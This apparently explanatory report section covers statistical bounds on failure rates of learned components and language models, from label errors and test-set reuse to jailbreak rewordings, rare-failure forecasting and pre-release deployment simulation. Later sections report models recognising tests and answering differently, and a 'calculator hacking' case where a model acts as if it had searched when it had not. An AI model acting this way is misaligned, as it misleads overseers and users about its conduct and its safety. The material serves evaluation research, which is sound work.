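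If label errors are independent of the component's failures, almost all of them cause correct outputs to be counted as failures. With two possible outputs, a label error rate e and a failure probability p, the expected failure rate in the test is p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e, which is 0.599% for p = 0.1% and e = 0.5%. The bound is then higher than necessary but safe. Kläs and colleagues warn against relying on this independence, because images that are hard for people to label are often hard for the component too. The overlap grows if a model drafts the labels and people only check them, since the draft may contain the same mistakes as the component's output.

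A test of how often a detector misses stop signs can leave out failures even if every label in the set is correct, because the set contains only images in which a labeller noticed a stop sign. If labellers overlook faded signs, the test excludes those images and any misses the detector makes on them.

Kläs and colleagues allow for the worst case by assuming that every label error hides a failure. If r is the failure rate according to the labels, then

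p ≤ r + e.

A label error rate of 0.1% uses up half their ceiling of 0.2%. In the test of 100,000 images at 99.99% confidence, the detector must then have fewer than 64 misses instead of fewer than 149. With a label error rate of 0.5%, even a test with no misses cannot support the claim. In a later version of the argument, *An Assurance Case Pattern to Argue Quantitative Safety Targets for AI Components* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues) multiplies e by the share of inputs within the intended scope, because its formula already counts every input outside that scope as a failure.

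They also doubt that reasonable effort makes label errors negligible, and cite *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021). It used an algorithm to find suspicious labels in ten popular test sets and had people check them. It estimated that on average at least 3.3% of labels were wrong, and at least 6% in ImageNet's validation set. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) had people recheck part of MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions for language models, and estimated that 6.5% of its questions contain an error. Nobody built these sets to support safety claims, but a test for a ceiling of 0.1% on the failure rate needs labels many times more accurate.

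### Relabelling a sample

A tester does not have to recheck all 100,000 labels. Suppose the detector disagrees with the label on 600 images. Experts recheck all 600 and find that the detector was wrong on 100 and the label was wrong on 500. This removes the 500 invented failures, but if the tester stopped here, the result would be too favourable because it would still miss every hidden failure, where the detector agrees with a wrong label.

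The experts therefore also recheck a random sample of the images on which the detector and the label agree. The failure probability is the sum of the rates of visible and hidden failures, so the tester can bound each rate at 97.5% confidence and add the two bounds. For 100 visible failures in 100,000 images, the bound is 0.122%. The bound on hidden failures can then be at most 0.078% if the total is to stay within 0.2%, so the experts must recheck about 4,700 images without finding a hidden failure. If they find one, the total rises to 0.24% and the claim fails.

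The method assumes the experts make no mistakes. They should work without seeing the detector's output, because otherwise they may simply agree with it.

### Choosing the best of several candidates

Developers usually train several models, and choosing the one with the fewest failures on the test set can make its bound too low. Suppose a developer tests 100 detectors, each with a failure probability of 0.1%, on the same 10,000 images. On average, a detector misses 10. If the detectors fail independently of each other, the best one will typically have only 3 misses by chance, which gives a 95% upper bound of 0.078%. The best detector's bound is below the true 0.1% whenever it has 4 misses or fewer, which happens in about 95% of such tests.

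The Bonferroni correction fixes this by dividing α by the number of candidates, m. The chance that any of the m bounds is too low is then at most m · (α/m) = α. This guarantee covers the chosen candidate's bound, whatever rule the developer uses to choose it. The candidates don't have to fail independently, which matters because they share the same images. For the best of the 100 detectors, α/m is 0.0005, and 3 misses give a bound of 0.139%.

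With the correction, the number of images required grows slowly with m, because the size of a test without failures depends on the logarithm of m/α. For a ceiling of 0.1%, the test requires 2,995 images for one candidate, 5,296 for 10, 7,598 for 100 and 9,899 for 1,000. Alternatively, the developer can choose the winner on separate images and test only that one on 2,995 new images, without the correction.

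A developer who tries 100 score thresholds on the test set and keeps the one with the fewest errors has likewise chosen among 100 candidates. The correction is unnecessary if the tester lists the thresholds beforehand, from the safest to the riskiest, and tests each at the full α until one fails. The tester can then accept a threshold whose failure rate is above the ceiling only if the first such threshold on the list passes. That threshold was fixed before the test, so its chance of passing is at most α.

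The exact bound also holds without a correction if the tester fixes the number of misses, k, in advance and sets the threshold so that exactly k of the n test signs score below it. The probability that a new sign scores below that threshold then has the beta distribution that gives the Clopper–Pearson bound for k misses.

### Repeated use of one test set

Correcting for reuse is harder in the usual development cycle, where a developer tests a model, changes it based on the result and tests again on the same data. Each version depends on earlier results, so the developer cannot list the candidates in advance.

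The effect of reusing a test set depends on what the developer learns from each test. If the tester answers only "pass" or "fail" and testing ends at the first pass, the correction for m candidates still works. The developer submits a second version only after one failure and a third only after two, so there is a single possible sequence of at most m versions. If each report instead places the miss rate in one of ten bands, the second version can be any of 10, the third any of 100, and after ten tests the number of possible versions exceeds a billion. Correcting for all of them raises the number of images that must be tested without a miss, for a 0.1% ceiling, from 5,296 to about 23,800. If the developer sees the test images, there is no useful count of the possible versions.

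Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) proposed a more general method in *The reusable holdout*. The analyst has a training set and a holdout set but can access the holdout only through an algorithm. For each quantity the analyst asks about, such as a model's accuracy, the algorithm compares the values on the two sets. If they differ by less than a threshold, it returns the training value, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout. Otherwise, it returns the holdout value with random noise added.

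In one experiment, the labels were random, so no classifier could be right more than half the time on new data. The analyst had 10,000 features and kept those that seemed to predict the label in both the training and the holdout set. With an ordinary holdout of 10,000 cases, the resulting classifier seemed to be about 63% accurate. With the reusable holdout, the estimate was correct, at about 50%.

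The number of large disagreements a holdout can handle grows roughly with the square of its size, far faster than with ordinary reuse. But the method guarantees answers only to within a fixed tolerance, and the number of cases it needs grows at least with the inverse square of that tolerance. A tolerance of 0.1 percentage points takes on the order of a million cases, so the method is better suited to developing models than to showing that failures are rare.

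In practice, reusing a test set often does less damage than these examples suggest. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) studied more than 100 competitions on the website Kaggle. Participants could repeatedly check their models against a public test set, while a second set, used once, decided the final ranking. Comparing scores on the two sets gave little evidence of substantial overfitting. The ImageNet replication likewise found no sign that years of tuning explained the drop in accuracy.

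One likely reason is that successive models resemble each other and fail on many of the same inputs, so a hundred versions give far fewer than a hundred independent chances of a lucky result. However, most of these models had error rates of several per cent. A bias of 0.1 percentage points would hardly affect a competition between them, but it would be as large as the bound itself in a claim that the failure rate is at most 0.1%.

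### Testing until the component passes

When a reactor protection system fails a test, engineers correct it and, as Salako and Zhao describe, resume testing with a new sequence of demands. Developers of learned components may instead reuse the old test set. Suppose a detector misses the sign in 5 of 1,000 test images, and the developer adds those 5 images to the training data. The new version will probably get them right. If its other answers don't change, it has no misses on the test set and the bound drops from 1.05% to 0.30%, although the detector may still miss 0.5% of new signs.

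Kläs and colleagues therefore treat the claim that the test data are new to the component as a separate part of the safety argument. Related cases can make this claim false even if nobody copied a test image into the training data. For example, if frames from one clip are in both sets, the detector has practically seen the test cases during training.

Using new test data for each version removes this problem but not the effect of repeated attempts. Suppose a developer keeps submitting versions whose failure probability is just above the ceiling. Each has a 5% chance of passing its own test, so after 14 attempts at least one is more likely than not to have passed. Each test has its stated confidence, but the developer releases only a version that passes.

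If the number of attempts is limited, the tester can divide α by that limit. Otherwise, the tester can use α/2 for the first attempt, α/4 for the second, α/8 for the third and so on. These values add up to at most α, however many attempts there are. For a ceiling of 0.1% and no misses, the first attempt requires about 3,690 images, and each further attempt requires about 690 more than the one before.

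### Whether a bound survives an update

If an assessor is confident that a retrained version is at least as safe as the old one, they can use conservative Bayesian inference to carry over some of the old test evidence, but they must justify that confidence separately.

A comparison of the two versions can provide it. The new version fails on an input only if the old one also fails on it or the two outputs differ. If d is the probability that they differ on an input from operation, then

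p(new) ≤ p(old) + d.

Estimating d requires a random sample of operational inputs that the developer did not use for the update, but no labels. Suppose the old detector passed 3,690 images without a miss, which gives a 97.5% bound of 0.10% on its failure probability. Suppose also that the two versions disagree on 20 of 100,000 new images, which gives a 97.5% bound of 0.031% on d. Adding the two bounds gives 95% confidence that the new version's failure probability is at most 0.131%. If a person checks the 20 images and finds that the new version is the wrong one on only 4, the total falls to 0.11%.

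This works well for small updates. If retraining changes 1% of the outputs, the bound on d alone is far above the ceiling, and the tester has to label about 1,000 images to find out which changes made the output worse. A new test on all 100,000 images would need about 100 times as many labels.

Some changes to the detector don't require a new test for missed signs. For example, if the developer only lowers the score at which the detector reports a sign, the detector still finds every sign it found before, so the old bound on misses still holds. The detector may raise more false alarms, however.

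## Can such a bound be given for a general-purpose language model?

A stop-sign detector does one job, so engineers can at least try to describe its inputs in advance. Nobody can list the uses of a language model that answers whatever people type. The same model drafts letters, writes code and answers medical questions, and its developer learns how people use it only after release. The model can also answer the same prompt differently each time, and some users deliberately look for prompts that make it fail.

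The exact binomial bound holds for a language model, as it does for a detector, if a tester draws prompts at random from real use, runs the model once on each with the settings that users get, and judges every answer correctly. These conditions are much harder to meet for a language model than for a detector, and the bound covers only the average failure rate over ordinary use.

### Random outputs

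When outputs are random, F(x) is the probability that the model fails on prompt x. One answer per prompt is enough for the bound, because each randomly drawn prompt still produces a failure with probability p. But the test has to sample outputs the same way as in operation. Some evaluators use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next word, but this gives one repeatable answer per prompt and leaves rarer ones untested.

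In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five safety-trained models 313 harmful questions. One asked for an email to trick people into revealing their bank details. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions. When it answered each question 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

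A question that draws a harmful answer once in 5,000 attempts has an 86% chance of doing so at least once in 10,000, yet it adds almost nothing to the average failure rate. To bound the average, a tester should therefore use many prompts and collect one answer to each. The average does not limit the probability that a user who keeps repeating one question will eventually get a harmful answer.

### Prompts chosen by an attacker

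The failure probability p is an average over prompts, weighted by how often each occurs. No single term in that sum can exceed the total, so for every prompt

F(x) ≤ p / Pr(x).

Suppose a test gives an upper bound of 0.03% on p. For a prompt that makes up 1% of use, the model's failure probability is then at most 3%. For a prompt that makes up less than 0.03% of use, the bound allows a failure probability of 100%. A jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's safety training, may be a paragraph nobody has typed before, so the model can fail on it every time and the bound will still be correct.

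An attacker may only need to reword a question. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of their questions 25 times each, without asking it to make them more effective. For one question, which asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B was about one in eight million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewording. An attacker can keep using a wording that works, whereas a random user faces the average risk over such wordings.

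If a tester knows the largest share of prompts that could come from attackers, they can count all of those prompts as failures, as Kläs and colleagues do for inputs outside the tested scope. If that share is 0.1%, a bound of 0.03% for everyone else becomes 0.13% overall. The overall bound stays valid, but it assumes that every attack succeeds. The share can also jump when someone publishes a working jailbreak. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) warns that jailbreaks can make catastrophic failures much more common in deployment.

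Developers look for such prompts by red teaming, in which people or programs try to make the model fail. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that red teaming shows where a model fails but not how likely it is to fail, because the search favours prompts that cause failures. They propose a search that keeps track of probability. It starts from an artificial distribution of prompts, built by turning random numbers into strings of tokens (words or pieces of words). It keeps the prompts with the worst answers, generates variations on them, and repeats this with a stricter threshold each time.

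For example, if three rounds each keep the worst 10% and a fifth of the final prompts reach the target severity, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.2, or 0.02%. Eshra and colleagues used the method to measure how often models give extremely long or repetitive answers. Their estimates varied greatly with the prompt distribution. They describe the estimates as reference values for comparing models, not as measures of how common the behaviour is in deployment.

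### NIST's two kinds of accuracy

Most published results for language models come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3), in which Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues distinguish two quantities that evaluators may want from a benchmark. Benchmark accuracy is the model's performance on exactly the questions in the set. Generalized accuracy is its performance on the wider population of similar questions that the set could have contained.

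The same average score estimates both, but with different uncertainty. Let θ be the model's chance of answering a particular question correctly, and suppose it answers each of n questions r times. For benchmark accuracy, the questions are fixed and only the answers vary, so the variance is

(average of θ(1 − θ)) / (nr).

For generalized accuracy, another draw of questions could have been easier or harder, which adds

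(variance of θ between questions) / n.

More answers per question shrink the first term but leave the second unchanged. Take 200 questions on which θ varies uniformly between 0 and 1:

| Answers per question | Standard error of benchmark accuracy | Standard error of generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 points | 3.5 points |
| 10 | 0.9 points | 2.2 points |
| 100 | 0.3 points | 2.1 points |

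With one answer per question, the two variances add up to the ordinary binomial variance. The usual standard error is therefore right for generalized accuracy and too large for benchmark accuracy.

Keller and colleagues compared methods on 22 models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. According to NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, the methods gave similar estimates of accuracy on GPQA-Diamond but different intervals. As expected, the intervals were wider for generalized accuracy than for benchmark accuracy, and some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

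A generalized linear mixed model, which estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each language model, gave the narrowest intervals for generalized accuracy. It requires more assumptions about the data than a plain average, but it separates variance between questions from variance between repeated answers to the same question. The language models averaged about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, reading small tables and judging logical arguments. Their answers to repeated questions were more consistent on the tables than on the arguments, but their accuracy varied more from one question to another. For the table task, an evaluator interested in generalized accuracy would therefore gain more from writing new questions than from repeating existing ones.

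Neither kind of accuracy gives the failure rate in operation. People don't send a chatbot science questions in the same proportions as GPQA-Diamond, and the population of "questions similar to these" is as vaguely defined as that of correctly labelled Flickr photographs in the ImageNet replication. But if the evaluator draws the questions at random from operation, the wider population is the operational profile and one minus the generalized accuracy is p, though benchmark accuracy would still describe only the questions drawn.

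### Failures at a million uses a day

Suppose a tester does have 10,000 prompts drawn at random from actual use, and the model fails on none of them. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on its failure probability is 0.03%. If the model is used one million times a day, the test cannot rule out 300 failures a day.

Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take about three million failure-free prompts at a million uses a day, and three billion at a billion uses a day. Angell and colleagues note that people already send language models billions of queries daily, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* treats direct sampling as infeasible for probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) expect events that nobody saw during development to become prominent in deployment for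 the same reason.

The number of failures also depends on what counts as a failure, so a developer who reports 300 failures a day has to say which definition they used. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure probability by the number of queries for each of three definitions of failure. The strictest counts only harmful answers, the next adds answers that should have been refusals, and the broadest also adds gibberish.

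### Forecasting rare failures from small samples

When a model's outputs are random, a test without failures can still be informative, because a prompt that produced a harmless answer may have, say, a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a harmful one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) calls this chance the prompt's elicitation probability, measures it for a small set of prompts, and forecasts its highest value in a much larger set.

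Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one prompt in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that for large n

−ln(−ln Q(n)) = c + d · ln n,

where c and d are constants. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, which shows that the upper tails of many distributions approach one of three standard shapes. They pick one of these, the Gumbel distribution, fit the line to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test and extend it.

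Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁵. The exponent has shrunk by a sixth, from 6 to 5. Under the formula, it shrinks by a sixth of its remaining value with every further factor of ten. One prompt in 10,000 should then exceed 10⁻⁴·¹⁷, and one in 100,000 should exceed 10⁻³·⁴⁷, or about 0.03%. A test of 1,000 prompts would probably not include either of these rarer prompts.

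In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a model write prompts asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 prompts for each. They calculated the probability that each of four Claude models would respond to a prompt with one particular harmful text, which takes far less computing than sampling answers. They then used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time.

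Across all sizes, 72% of forecasts of the highest probability were that accurate, but the average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 powers of ten). If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, so as upper bounds they would have had about 66% coverage, far below the 95% usual in safety claims.

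In a smaller experiment that was closer to real misuse, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 full answers to each of 10,000 prompts from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telltale keyword. Their forecasts were off by a factor of only 1.5 on average. They also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving options in multiple-choice questions, and their errors for the highest probability were again small.

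These forecasts go beyond the binomial bound because they assume a shape for the tail, which is hard to confirm from ten data points. The test prompts must also come from the same distribution as the later ones. The attackers in the experiments did not adapt to the model. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) explains that a forecast can be wrong if deployment contains a rare kind of input that the test set lacks. It proposes training models so that forecasts from small samples become more accurate.

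Angell and colleagues improve how each prompt's failure probability is measured, for which Jones and colleagues mostly used the probability of a fixed text. They adjust the model's internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more often, then correct for this with importance sampling over answers instead of inputs. The method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling and can estimate a probability of about 10⁻⁴ from 500 answers. But it requires access to the model's weights, so it is not a black-box test.

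They used the estimates from 30% of their 7,725 reworded questions to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, with good results. But the second set is only about twice as large as the first. Their description also suggests that they split the rewordings individually. If so, nearly every original question has versions in both sets, much as frames from one video clip can end up in both training and test data.

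### Models that recognise a test

A language model, unlike an image classifier, may detect signs that it is being tested and answer differently. Let G(x) be its failure probability on prompt x when it takes the situation for a test, and F(x) its failure probability when it does not. If it recognises every test, the test estimates Σ G(x) · Pr(x) instead of Σ F(x) · Pr(x). The result can then be wrong even if the prompts have exactly the right distribution, and reweighting them cannot help because the weights Pr(x) are already correct.

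Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of prompts when it recognises a test and on 1% otherwise. A test of 10,000 well-sampled prompts would produce about 10 failures, which gives a 95% upper bound of 0.17%. If the model mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, its failure probability in operation is 0.96%, more than five times the bound.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured recognition for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They compared real ChatGPT conversations with a collection of common tests of ability and safety:

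| Sign of recognition | Common tests | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model, when asked, classifies the transcript as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| The model reasons about the oversight process | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |
| The model's reasoning mentions a test of its alignment | 1.20–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |

The first row shows that the model can recognise tests when asked, but not that it does so unprompted. Its judgements relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". The other two rows come from the reasoning the model wrote while answering. Monitors more often judged that thoughts about being tested had affected its decisions in alignment tests than in simulated real use. None of these figures measures how much the failure rate changes, so a tester cannot use them to correct a bound.

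Sampling prompts from real use removes the exam-style clues but can leave others. For example, a test may drop the earlier part of a conversation or connect the model to tools that return nothing. Williams and colleagues warn that even subtle mismatches like these can reveal to a model that it is being tested.

### Sampling real use

The obvious remedy is to test the model on actual conversations in conditions as close to real use as possible. Developers have traditionally published something else. In its system card for GPT-5.5, the safety document that accompanies the model, OpenAI (2026) says that the results come from offline evaluations unless the card notes otherwise. OpenAI's cards include results on "challenging prompts", which come from real use but which OpenAI selected because they had made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues set these results beside the rates in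 ChatGPT conversations. For GPT-5.4 they include:

| Kind of disallowed content | Failure rate on challenging prompts | Failure rate in real use |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 0.063% |
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 0.014% |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 0.110% |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 0.011% |

Sexual content was eight times as common as graphic violence in real use but less than half as common in the model's responses to the challenging prompts, so no fixed factor converts one column into the other. The last row also shows that a hard test can miss failures that occur in ordinary use.

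Williams and colleagues propose to simulate the deployment of a new model before its release. They take a random sample of conversations with the previous model, cut each one off after a user message, and let the new model write the next reply. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, judges whether the reply shows any of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they apply the same procedure to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026.

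The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the later rates. When a rate for disallowed content changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the challenging prompts. Signs of test recognition were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same. Williams and colleagues revised these forecasts after the model's release but fixed them before looking at the outcomes.

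The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. If the forecast used all of the roughly 200,000 conversations in the sample from the previous model, it was based on about three cases, and the exact 95% upper bound would be 3.9 per 100,000, a ninth of the actual rate. Sampling error therefore explains little of the gap. Williams and colleagues attribute most of it to differences between the simulated and the real environment, and calculate that without them their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

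They also used a binomial bound to search for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed. They assumed that their audit would detect any new kind that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. A kind that appears 20 times on average, a rate of about 0.003%, has a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If there are up to ten such kinds, the Bonferroni correction limits the chance of missing any of them to 5%. The audit found nothing new in GPT-5.4. At a million uses a day, a new kind of misbehaviour just below the 0.003% threshold would still occur almost 30 times a day.

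Privacy limits which conversations a developer can sample. OpenAI removed identifying information and used only conversations from users who allow it to use their data. Williams and colleagues also left out temporary chats, business accounts, API use and conversations with attached files. A bound from the remaining conversations applies only to those kinds of use. If the excluded conversations make up 30% of use, counting them all as failures gives a bound above 30%. To get a smaller one, the developer has to argue that the excluded conversations are similar to the sampled ones.

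Labelling is harder at such low rates. The rate of extremist content in GPT-5.4's replies was 4.6 per 100,000, so a judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 20,000 would roughly double the measured rate. Missed failures are more dangerous for an upper bound because they can make it too low. To show with 95% confidence that they make up at most 0.003% of replies, people would have to recheck about 100,000 randomly chosen replies from private conversations that the judge had passed, and find no failures. Comparing forecasts with later results does not reveal these failures, because the same judge misses them both times.

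Use also changes over time. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, rates varied more within one model's life than from one model to the next, although updates to the models' instructions may explain part of this. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling the most recent conversations. When they used WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Outside researchers can use such public data without a developer's private records. But even the latest records cannot show what people will ask once a model gains new abilities or tools.

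Tool use adds another difficulty, because a new model may take actions that the old one never tried, and testing it on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' responses in programming tasks from OpenAI's staff. When the simulating model had access to the original code and records of earlier tool responses, among other aids, a model asked to pick the real transcript chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, about as often as by guessing.
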